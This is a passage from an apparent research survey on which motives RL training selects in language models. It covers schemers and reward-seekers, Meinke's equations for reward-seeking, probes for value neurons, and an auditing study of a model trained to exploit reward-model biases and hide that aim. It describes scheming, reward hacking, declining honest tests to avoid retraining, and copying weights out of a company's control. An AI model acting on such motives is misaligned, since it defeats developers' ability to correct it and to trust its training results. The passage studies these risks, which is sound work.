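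Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that training will produce schemers. A schemer has to work out that a good score serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to defect, and this extra reasoning could hurt its performance. Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, given that they produced a goal-directed model with situational awareness.

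### The causal graph of the behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris generalise these accounts in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They analyse cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would substantially change the probabilities of the model's actions in many contexts. Reinforcement learning changes each pattern's influence based on the behaviour it produces.

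They then ask which patterns cause their own influence to grow. Their example is a coding model whose reward on each episode is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. In simplified form, the main line of their causal graph is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A pattern's fitness is how much the actions it causes increase its own influence during deployment, when people put the model to real use. One can estimate a motive's fitness by finding its target on the graph and asking whether a model that competently pursued that target would also increase the motive's influence.

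Training can favor a model whose goal has no effect on the weight update. For example, a model may pursue a high reward number in the log files, which the update does not use. Training favors this model as long as its best way to get a high number is to pass the tests. If it gains the ability to edit the log directly, this goal stops helping it gain influence.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motive that are maximally fit on this graph:

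- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers belong here because, in this graph, all influence comes through reward.
- **Schemers** want something that influence in deployment would help bring about. If a model wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it needs power, and so it wants to remain influential.
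- **Mixtures of narrower drives**, which the article calls kludges, combine motives that each work in some contexts. A model might want to pass whatever tests it sees, to please the reward model and to close every bracket it opens, without any general concern for reward.

The motive developers intend may be less fit than any of these. Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each and, by mistake, one passes only if the code gives a wrong answer. A model motivated only to write correct code scores 9. A reward-seeker and a competent schemer score 10, as does a model with a mixture of drives that includes passing faulty tests. Developers can narrow the difference by correcting the test or by changing the instructions to ask for what the test rewards.

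These motives lead to different behavior in what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. Developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and the model may understand that they will retrain it if it accepts.

| Motive | Why the model satisfies the faulty test | What it would do in an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | The test raises its reward | Accept the offer |
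| Influence in deployment | Reward increases its influence | Decline, to avoid retraining |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | It needs influence to reach the goal | Probably decline, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrower drives | One of its drives is to satisfy tests | Depends on the drives |

Developers test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. Once the graph includes these steps, strict reward-seekers are no longer maximally fit. Schemers and models that seek influence directly have a reason to pass the tests, so careless testing could favour them.

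Treating the three families as equally fit is also an idealisation. A schemer might see a better route to its goal than staying influential, such as copying its weights out of the company's control, and it could lose influence by trying. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

### Why equal rewards leave the motive undecided

Two motives that lead to the same actions in every training episode earn the same reward, so training on that reward can't select between them. The reward also doesn't determine whether training changes a model's motives or its beliefs. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that when a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer, training might leave its motive intact and teach it that developers want hard-coded answers.

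The same problem arises within the family of fitness-seekers. Redwood Research describes a model that cares about the return on each action instead of the reward on the whole episode. The return on an action at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. Language models usually receive one reward, at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so a return-seeker and a reward-seeker behave in the same way throughout training.

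Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what training does to motives that earn equal reward. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i controls a share wᵢ of the responses and earns an average reward rᵢ. Softmax logits set the shares, and training changes only those logits. This is the three-action example with whole policies in place of actions. They prove that under exact, continuous updates the share of every policy with less than the maximum reward tends to zero. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the maximum r and the mixture's mean reward is r̄, the ratio of their shares follows

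d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r − r̄).

If policy 1 starts with the larger share, the right-hand side is positive, so policy 1's lead grows as long as the model still loses some reward.

For example, suppose that the coding model fixes the bug because it wants to help the user in 20% of its attempts, fixes it because it wants reward in 10%, and fails in 70%. A fix scores 1 and a failure scores 0. By the time failures fall to 1%, the formula gives a share of about 92.5% for the helpful motive and 6.5% for the reward motive, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 14. If the two starting shares are swapped, the reward motive ends up ahead by the same margin. The success rate is the same at every point in both runs, so developers who watched only the training curve couldn't tell which motive had become dominant.

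In one of Geodesic's toy models, two patterns of thought, labelled aligned and misaligned, earn equal reward in training but lead to different behaviour outside it. Only the run that starts with more of the aligned pattern behaves well in new situations.

A favourable start offers less protection when hacking earns more than honest work. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. A model that starts out equally likely to do either learns to hack. If hacking is rare at the start, the model first learns to work honestly and then, with enough training, switches to hacking. Because sampling is random, a model with a favourable start may also happen to try the hack early and learn it.

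### Simplicity, speed and the influence of pretraining

Several motives earn the same reward, so predicting which one a model will learn depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything besides reward that makes one pattern more likely than another. They compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which fitness updates the priors but does not necessarily override them.

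One such prior is simplicity. A network may need fewer parameters to store one goal that applies everywhere, such as getting reward, than to store a separate drive for every kind of task. Training on unfamiliar tasks also favours a general motive. If a model has no drive suited to a new environment but can work out what would be rewarded there, training strengthens the motive that uses this knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models learning general patterns in text, which help on many documents, instead of memorising each document.

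The advantage shrinks if training is less varied than it looks. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, perhaps a few reward models and some test suites, and a model would then need only one drive for each to earn the maximum reward. Carlsmith adds that any capable model will need detailed concepts of reward, honesty and human values whatever its goal, so a simple goal may save only the small step of connecting one of these concepts to the model's motives.

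Simplicity may also favour reward-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs a rule that it should pursue reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If pursuing reward always serves that goal during training, the rule never affects what the model does. Redwood Research suggests that the circuitry for the rule might then degrade or never form, leaving a model that simply pursues reward. However, a counting argument favours schemers because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that the number of possible goals is not informative unless one also knows how likely a neural network is to learn each of them.

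Speed favours narrower drives, because a model with a drive to check leap years can check them at once, whereas a reward-seeker has to infer what the grader wants, and a schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal. Another commenter thought this was really a form of selection, since slowness matters only if it lowers reward. Someone replied that some limits don't depend on reward. For example, the number of layers in a network limits how many sequential calculations it can do before it produces the next word. The advantage of narrow drives may also be smaller than it seems, because a reward-seeker can store quick habits and reason about reward only when those habits fail.

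Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, supplies the prior with the most visible influence on current models. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models finish reinforcement learning without learning hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. They expect pretraining's influence to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Pretraining might also affect what kind of reward a model seeks. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) notes that people usually write about an AI system in the singular, by its model name. A model trained on such text might at first pursue reward for every copy of itself, and this tendency could persist if training does little to discourage it.

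Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that if reward reveals little about a model's motives, developers could influence which motives it tries out during training without blocking its access to high-reward actions. They consider this safer than blocking high rewards, which could itself lead to deception.

The approach works less well if motives depend on the exact order of events in training, because a single graph of a typical episode leaves out this history. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, graders catch and penalise a model's early attempts at a hack, and the model never tries a subtler version that would have earned more.

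### Meinke's toy model

Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) puts the case for general habits into equations. The toy model supposes that one can label every attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not. In a given environment, p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, S is their average reward and L is the average reward of the other attempts. Meinke calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because it rests on habits that suit one environment and may not carry over to others. Expected reward is

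R = p·S + (1 − p)·L.

The skill gap is S − L. In a coding task with hidden tests, the gap is positive if attempts that start by guessing what the tests cover pass more often than other attempts.

Meinke writes p, S and L as sigmoid functions of three variables z, x and y. A sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and z is the log-odds of p, or ln(p/(1 − p)). Gradient ascent on R then gives

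dz/dt = a_z · p(1 − p) · (S − L),

dx/dt = a_x · p · S(1 − S),

dy/dt = a_y · (1 − p) · L(1 − L).

The constants a are learnabilities, which set how quickly training can change each variable. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common whenever the skill gap is positive. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and improvement slows as the skill nears its maximum of 1. Both skills can reach that maximum, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking becomes common before the local skill closes the gap.

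In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with an advantage that the local skill is slow to remove, or start without one but improve so fast that it soon gains one.

Meinke then adds transfer between environments. If the coding model reasons about its tests more often when it fixes date bugs, it may also do so somewhat more often when it fixes currency bugs. In the simplest version, N environments are identical and a change in one passes a fraction c of itself to each of the others. The effective learnability becomes

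a · (1 + c(N − 1)).

With c = 0.1 and 21 environments, for example, learning is three times as fast. If reward-seeking transfers in this way and local skills don't, each added environment speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but not of local skills.

More diverse training can offset a lower initial share of reward-seeking. Meinke defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It rises as the initial share falls, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another. The simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. Because Meinke rescaled them for comparison, only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the number of environments.

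### A simplified calculation

A simplified version of Meinke's model shows how transfer can change the result. Suppose the log-odds of reward-seeking grow at a rate equal to the skill gap. The gap starts at 0.2 and decays at a rate of 0.1 as the local skill catches up, so at time t it is 0.2·e^(−0.1t). Over all time, the log-odds grow by a total of 0.2/0.1 = 2.

If reward-seeking starts at 1%, its log-odds start at about −4.6. If training adds 2, the log-odds rise to −2.6, or about 7%. If transfer from other environments triples that growth, training adds 6 instead, and the log-odds rise to about 1.4, or 80%. The starting model and the advantage in each environment are the same in both cases.

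This simplification leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which makes a rare habit grow much more slowly. Restoring it changes the numbers a great deal:

| | Growth depends only on the gap | Growth also depends on p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Final share from a 1% start, no transfer | 7% | 1.02% |
| Final share from a 1% start, threefold transfer | 80% | 1.06% |
| Transfer needed to reach 50% from a 1% start | 2.3-fold | 54-fold |
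| Transfer needed to reach 50% from a 0.1% start | 3.5-fold | 506-fold |

With the factor included, a starting share ten times lower needs almost ten times as much transfer. This would produce a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, like the one Meinke reports. At c = 0.1, reaching 50% takes about 530 environments from a 1% start and about 5,050 from a 0.1% start. Diversity can still make up for a low prior, but far more diversity is needed. The algorithm determines which column is closer to real training, since some methods rescale their updates in a way that compensates for rare actions.

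### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts in which the model does think about it. Meinke thinks this is probably unrealistic. The coding model has to write working code either way, so learning a file format should help both kinds of attempt. Meinke suggests a version in which skill gained without thinking about reward also improves reward-seeking attempts, and expects reward-seeking to win more easily in that version. But if what the model learned by thinking about tests also improved its ordinary attempts, the skill gap between the two kinds would close sooner.

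A commenter wanted the model to account for the extra computation that reasoning requires. If reward-seeking relies mostly on skills specific to each environment, an AI might do better by improving those skills directly, without the extra reasoning. But learning separate skills for every environment also takes more training, which favours a habit that works in all of them.

A penalty on long reasoning could reverse the result of the simplified calculation. Suppose the penalty lowers reward by 0.02 whenever the model thinks about the grader during an attempt. The advantage of 0.2·e^(−0.1t) drops below this at about t = 23. From then on, reward-seeking attempts score worse than the others, and training makes them rarer. The habit would persist only if training kept supplying environments in which the model's local skills are poor.

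The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking by how well it generalises, but rejected the idea because arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Meinke agreed, and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want also generalise well. Pausing to reconsider is one example. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response after reinforcement learning on mathematics, up from 0.3 before.

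The selection argument therefore applies to any habit that helps across many tasks. Training will favor reasoning about the grader over other such habits only if it brings reward that careful work and attention to the user's request do not. It clearly can when graders make mistakes, as with the test that expects a wrong answer, or when a task leaves out details that the tests check. If the tests reward exactly what the user asked for, a model that tries to satisfy the user can score just as well.

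### Which premises have been measured

The claim with the best experimental support is that training selects among patterns a model already has. Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on examples of two artificial personas. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model acted as each persona about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. Afterward, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were identical.

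A larger version of the experiment gives evidence on whether training favors one general pattern or a mixture of narrow ones. It used six labels, A to F, and twenty personas, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. The researchers rewarded correct answers on A, D and F. The model could have earned full reward by using different personas for different labels, but it settled on the one persona that answered all three. One would expect this if strengthening a persona on one label also strengthens it on the others. However, the researchers had built them to be general, and none of the personas reasoned about reward.

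Evidence from ordinary language models also suggests that the starting model matters, though it doesn't show anything about motives. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, researchers generated answers with a model from before reinforcement learning and replaced its word choices only where the trained model's top choice differed. Replacing about 4% of the choices recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an unresolved debate about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Some studies find that it mainly draws out abilities from pretraining, and that even random rewards can improve mathematical reasoning. Another finds that long training with periodic resets can produce strategies absent from the original model.

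Reasoning about graders arises in real training, as the o3 transcripts show, and researchers have measured how its effect on behaviour changed during that training. But the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer coefficients in Meinke's equations have not been measured for a real language model. Meinke offers no estimates of them and thinks that analysing existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult because so many things change at once.

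Meinke proposes building small test cases instead. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and train a language model on examples until it reasons that way at a chosen rate. They would then apply reinforcement learning, first in single environments and then in groups. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate when the group is larger.

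## Internal estimates of expected reward

Meinke's toy model covers attempts in which a model reasons about what its grader wants. A model might also carry something much simpler, a running estimate of how likely its current attempt is to succeed. Researchers have found signals like this in several language models. It is harder to tell whether the signals are about the reward from training, because in most of these experiments an answer earns reward exactly when it is correct.

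### Value and temporal-difference error

When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the value of a state, V(s), is the probability of succeeding from that state. This probability depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same half-finished patch has a higher value for a strong coding model than for a weak one.

With a discount γ on later rewards, the temporal-difference error becomes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

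Suppose the coding model fixes a bug in two steps. It chooses a function to edit, then submits a patch. Half the time it chooses the faulty function, and its patch then passes the tests 90% of the time. Otherwise the patch passes 10% of the time. The value at the start is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With γ = 1, an attempt that begins with the right function has these errors:

| Event | Calculation | Error |
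|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the faulty function | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Its patch then passes | 1 + 0 − 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Or its patch then fails | 0 + 0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |

In a successful attempt, most of the positive prediction error occurs at the first step, although the reward arrives at the second. The errors always add up to the final reward minus the starting estimate, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

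Reinforcement learning does not require the policy to contain an estimate of expected reward. PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic, to make this estimate, and GRPO does not use a critic. But the policy's activations often contain enough information to estimate expected reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a training method that replaces the critic with an estimator that takes the policy's activations as input and needs little compute. According to *Right Makes Might* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that a linear probe on activations predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

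### Neurons that predict success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looked for value estimates mainly in models solving mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of a partly written solution was the chance that the model would eventually answer correctly.

Their probe is a small two-layer network. It reads the activations at one layer of the language model after each token (a word or part of a word) and outputs a single number. The researchers trained it to minimise

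L = E[ Σₜ δₜ² ],

the average over solutions of the summed squared temporal-difference errors. Within a solution, the error is γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁), with γ almost exactly 1, which pushes each estimate to agree with the one before. At the end it is r − V(s_T), which ties the estimates to whether the answer was correct. The researchers could have fitted every estimate directly to the final result, but they thought that such a probe might rely on fixed features of the question.

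They then read the estimate at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

To find out how many neurons the probe needed, Xu and colleagues removed its inputs one group at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights. (A "neuron" here is one number in the list of activations at a layer.) They tested Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500. The probe's AUC stayed roughly level even with less than 1% of the neurons left. They call these remaining neurons "value neurons", and found similar sets in Llama and Phi models and on coding and instruction-following tasks.

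The value neurons predict success only moderately well at this early point. Across four small models and two benchmarks, their average AUC was 0.67 at the best pruning level, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Prediction improves after the model has written its solution, with AUCs mostly above 0.8 on a different set of problems.

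Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the temporal-difference error of each paragraph in a solution. They calculated the true errors by having the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph and comparing the success rates. They kept only paragraphs where the rate changed by more than 0.3. The probe again relied mostly on a small set of neurons, which the researchers named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In the examples the researchers chose to show, the activation of one of these, neuron 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

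Averaged over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, though, the rank correlation between predicted and true errors was only 0.28. The best layer can still be useful. When the researchers had three models write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random picks.

### What happens when the value neurons are removed

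A probe can detect a signal that the model does not use, so Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on MATH500. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, normally scores 75.2%.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

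Removing neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token had no harmful effect. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero, by contrast, lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the ARC reasoning benchmark, but accuracy rose slightly on one test of factual recall and fell slightly on another.

These neurons clearly matter, but the size of the effect is a reason to doubt that their role is to estimate value. A model without a value estimate might leave mistakes uncorrected or stop too early, but it should still solve some easy problems. Accuracy fell to 1.2% in layer 5, so the neurons there probably do other work that the model needs in order to reason at all. The factual questions usually need only a few words, so a fault that builds up over a long solution might not affect them.

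Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of solutions might pick out different neurons, and that value neurons may overlap with neurons that simply have large activations. Removing several kinds of unusually large or influential activations in layer 2 did not do nearly as much damage as removing the value neurons, but they still leave the problem open. They say an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

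*Refit the Probe* (2026) identifies another gap in experiments like this. After researchers delete the single direction that a probe reads, a new probe can often find the same information elsewhere in the activations. The remedy is to train a new probe after the deletion. Xu and colleagues deleted sets of neurons, not a single direction, but the same check would help. If a new probe could still predict success from the damaged activations, a loss of value information could not explain the drop in accuracy.

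Their transfer tests suggest that the probe detects a fairly general signal. Value neurons identified on GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC overlapped more than expected by chance. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, with an AUC of 0.69, though question length did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.66.

### Temporal-difference signals for rewards in the prompt

There is better evidence that a language model uses temporal-difference errors when the rewards appear in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a simple game. The model chose left or right to reach an "apple" or "orange" state, then chose again and received points. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise reward and a record of earlier rounds. Over 30 rounds, the model often learned the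 best route.

The researchers compared its choices with those of Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Q-learning updates these values with the error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This algorithm fitted the model's choices better than a version that cared only about immediate points, and far better than a rule of repeating past actions.

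To look for the error inside the model, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error and jumped when they changed the rules of the game partway through. Setting this one feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. Setting the feature in the same block that was least correlated with the error to zero did not make the model play less like a Q-learner.

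They found the same pattern when the model had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid. Deleting four features that tracked the agent's errors substantially lowered the model's accuracy, while deleting four unrelated features hardly lowered it.

All of this is in-context reinforcement learning, and the researchers describe the model as trained only to predict text. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can compute reward errors without having been trained with rewards, which weakens the case for treating such a signal as evidence that a model was trained with reinforcement learning.

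The signal does not need to concern reward. In another task, which involved no points, the model read a sequence of nodes visited by a random walk through a network. The researchers found features that tracked the temporal-difference error for predicting which nodes would come up later. Deleting one of these features cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next node from 24.3% to 18.9%. The same calculation applies to any quantity that a model has to predict over time.

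### Predicting the feedback from fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to train a model on known feedback and then try to recover that feedback from its activations. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) tests this approach on small models. It defines "learned feedback patterns" as any changes in a model's activations during fine-tuning that improve its performance on the fine-tuning task.

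One experiment used PPO to train three models, each with at most 160 million parameters, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a published list that scores words from −4 to +4. Because every word's score was known, it was possible to check whether a probe recovered it.

The researchers trained the probe on sets of three sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For each set, they measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay". They trained the probe to predict these distances, counting the distance for "great" as positive and the one for "awful" as negative.

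The probe recovered little of the graded reward. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true scores was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three models, and only the 0.09 was statistically significant. For example, the probe gave the word "precious" a score of −0.81 when the true score was 2.7. But it got the sign right for between 76% and 92% of words. A model that had learned only to prefer pleasant words to unpleasant ones would produce roughly this pattern.

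The other experiments had much more striking results. Marks and colleagues trained four models to prefer helpful and harmless answers, and other versions of the same four to prefer toxic ones. For each one, they fitted a probe to distinguish texts the model's training would have favoured from texts it would have penalised. Every probe was at least 99.8% accurate.

This result doesn't show that the probes had found the training signal, even though the two groups of models had opposite preferences. The texts were rewrites that another language model had made more or less toxic, and the researchers swapped the labels for the toxic models. A probe that recognised toxic language would therefore score nearly 100% in both groups, with its output reversed in one. Such a probe would work on any model that can tell polite text from abuse, fine-tuned or not. The baseline in the film-review experiment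 doesn't address this, because it was an untrained probe, rather than a probe on an untrained language model.

### The reward implicit in a policy

A trained policy also contains a reward function in a purely mathematical sense. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses this fact to derive DPO, a method for training language models on human preferences without a separate reward model.

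The derivation starts from the usual objective for training on preferences. For a prompt x, the policy π should write answers y that earn high reward without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. Now define a new policy that multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

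π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy affects only the second term, which is highest when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimal policy, and the reward equals β times the log ratio of the trained to the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

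Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln 1.6 = 0.235 and 0.5 × ln 0.4 = −0.458, a difference of 0.693. If people choose between answers according to the standard Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.693)), or about two thirds. DPO adjusts the policy to fit such predictions to people's choices. The term that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted.

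This calculation does not show that the model represents its reward. It needs the probabilities of both the trained model and its reference, and a trained model does not normally have access to its reference while it runs. The calculation also works for any pair of policies that give every answer some probability. For example, one could add random noise to a model's weights, compare the result with the original, and compute a reward function for which the noisy model would be optimal. Even the three-action policy from the earlier example has an implicit reward, although it represents nothing.

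The formula holds only under certain assumptions, even as a description of the reward used in training. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) includes among the assumptions that the policy must be flexible enough to take any form the optimum requires. Training must also reach that optimum. Otherwise, the log ratio gives a reward function that would justify the policy's behaviour but may differ from the one used to train it.

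Xu and colleagues used a version of this log ratio to choose between paragraphs, in the test where their dopamine probe scored 72.3%. The log ratio scored 63.5%, below the 66.1% from choosing at random, although it beat random choice on GSM8K.

Implicit reward differs from a value estimate because the log ratio omits the prompt-dependent term, β log Z(x). This term equals the optimal policy's expected reward on the prompt, minus the penalty. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would raise the prompt's value by 10 but leave the optimal policy unchanged. A policy's probabilities can therefore show which answers training favoured, but not how much reward to expect.

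### Confidence, quality and completeness

A probe that predicts reward may instead be detecting something correlated with reward, such as the model's confidence in its answer. Xu and colleagues define the value of a state as the probability that the model will answer correctly, so a perfect value estimate would equal perfectly calibrated confidence. To tell the two apart, researchers need tasks where correct answers lose reward. For example, the faulty test from the previous section passes only if the code gives a wrong answer. When the coding model writes correct code for that test, a confidence signal should stay high while an estimate of reward should fall. None of these studies includes such a case.

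Another candidate is a general sense of quality or success that the model had before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues tested for this by comparing Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. When value neurons are defined as the top 1% of neurons in each model, the original model shares about 44% of its value neurons with each trained model, compared with 1% expected by chance. The two trained models share slightly fewer with each other, about 38%. Most of what the probe finds in a trained model therefore seems to come from pretraining, though the shared neurons may respond to different things after reinforcement learning.

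Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, examined that possibility by training language models to move through mazes made of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. Stepping on a ruler earned a reward, stepping on a rolodex brought a penalty, and stepping on a receipt was neutral. The researchers then computed directions for moves towards rulers and moves towards rolodexes from the models' activations, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

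Steering with the punished direction made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more doubt and keep backtracking. Steering with the rewarded direction had the opposite effects. Both directions had the same effects in models that had never seen the mazes. Han reports in a summary of the work, *How's it going*, that in those models the directions also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so confidence does not fully explain the result. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already had a representation of how well things are going relative to their goals, and that training on the mazes made use of it.

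Training changed what the signal responded to, since the signal differed between rulers and rolodexes only in the models trained on the mazes. A signal can therefore exist before reinforcement learning and later come to track what was rewarded.

A third candidate is how complete the solution looks. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions and found a small set of features that cleanly separated the two groups.

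They then checked how much of the difference they could detect without looking inside the model. A simple classifier based on word and phrase counts reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed final answer reached about 0.70, though this varied widely between splits of the data. Almost all of the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. A ready-made sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, without any selection by reward, had no features that separated the groups. Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute their original result largely to fitting the form of finished solutions in one dataset.

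Xu and colleagues' probe works before the model has written anything, which completeness cannot explain. The difficulty of the question is a more likely rival explanation there, as the results for question length suggest. Completeness could account for some of the higher AUC at the end of a solution, and a classifier trained only on the text of those solutions would show how much.

### Training on opposed rewards

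The most informative control would apply one fixed probe to two models trained on opposed rewards. Developers could fit a probe for expected success on a coding model using other tasks, then train two copies of the model, one with tests that reward code for handling empty files and the other with tests that reward code for crashing on them. They would then apply the probe to both copies as they process the same patches. The probe should give similar results for both copies if it tracks correctness or completeness, but rank the patches in opposite orders if it tracks expected reward.

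Marks and colleagues trained models on opposed preferences but fitted a new probe to each one, which removes the contrast. Han and colleagues came closer to such a contrast by swapping the rewarded and punished emoji. They found the same effects, which shows that the directions depend on what training rewarded and not on the emoji themselves. They did not know whether the signal follows the total reward of an attempt at a maze, though Han expected it to separate high-reward attempts from low-reward ones.

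Even if the two coding models gave opposite readings, the signal could be estimating either reward or success at whatever the model learned to do by being rewarded. Training a third copy to write crashing code by imitating examples, without any reward, would help to decide between these explanations. Han and colleagues ran this comparison in their mazes, and the effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. That result supports the view that the signal estimates success at a learned goal, because the imitating models had no reward to estimate.

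## Internal representations of the grader or reward model

A model can estimate its own success without any information about its grader. To represent its grader, the coding model would also need to encode, for example, that another language model will read its patch and give higher scores to code with many comments. Researchers have looked for such information in a model built to contain it and in models that Anthropic trained for release.

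### A model taught what reward models prefer

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this aim, then had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study.

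They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. The documents claim, for example, that reward models prefer answers that end by recommending films. After this training, the model could repeat the claim and attribute it to a study from Oxford.

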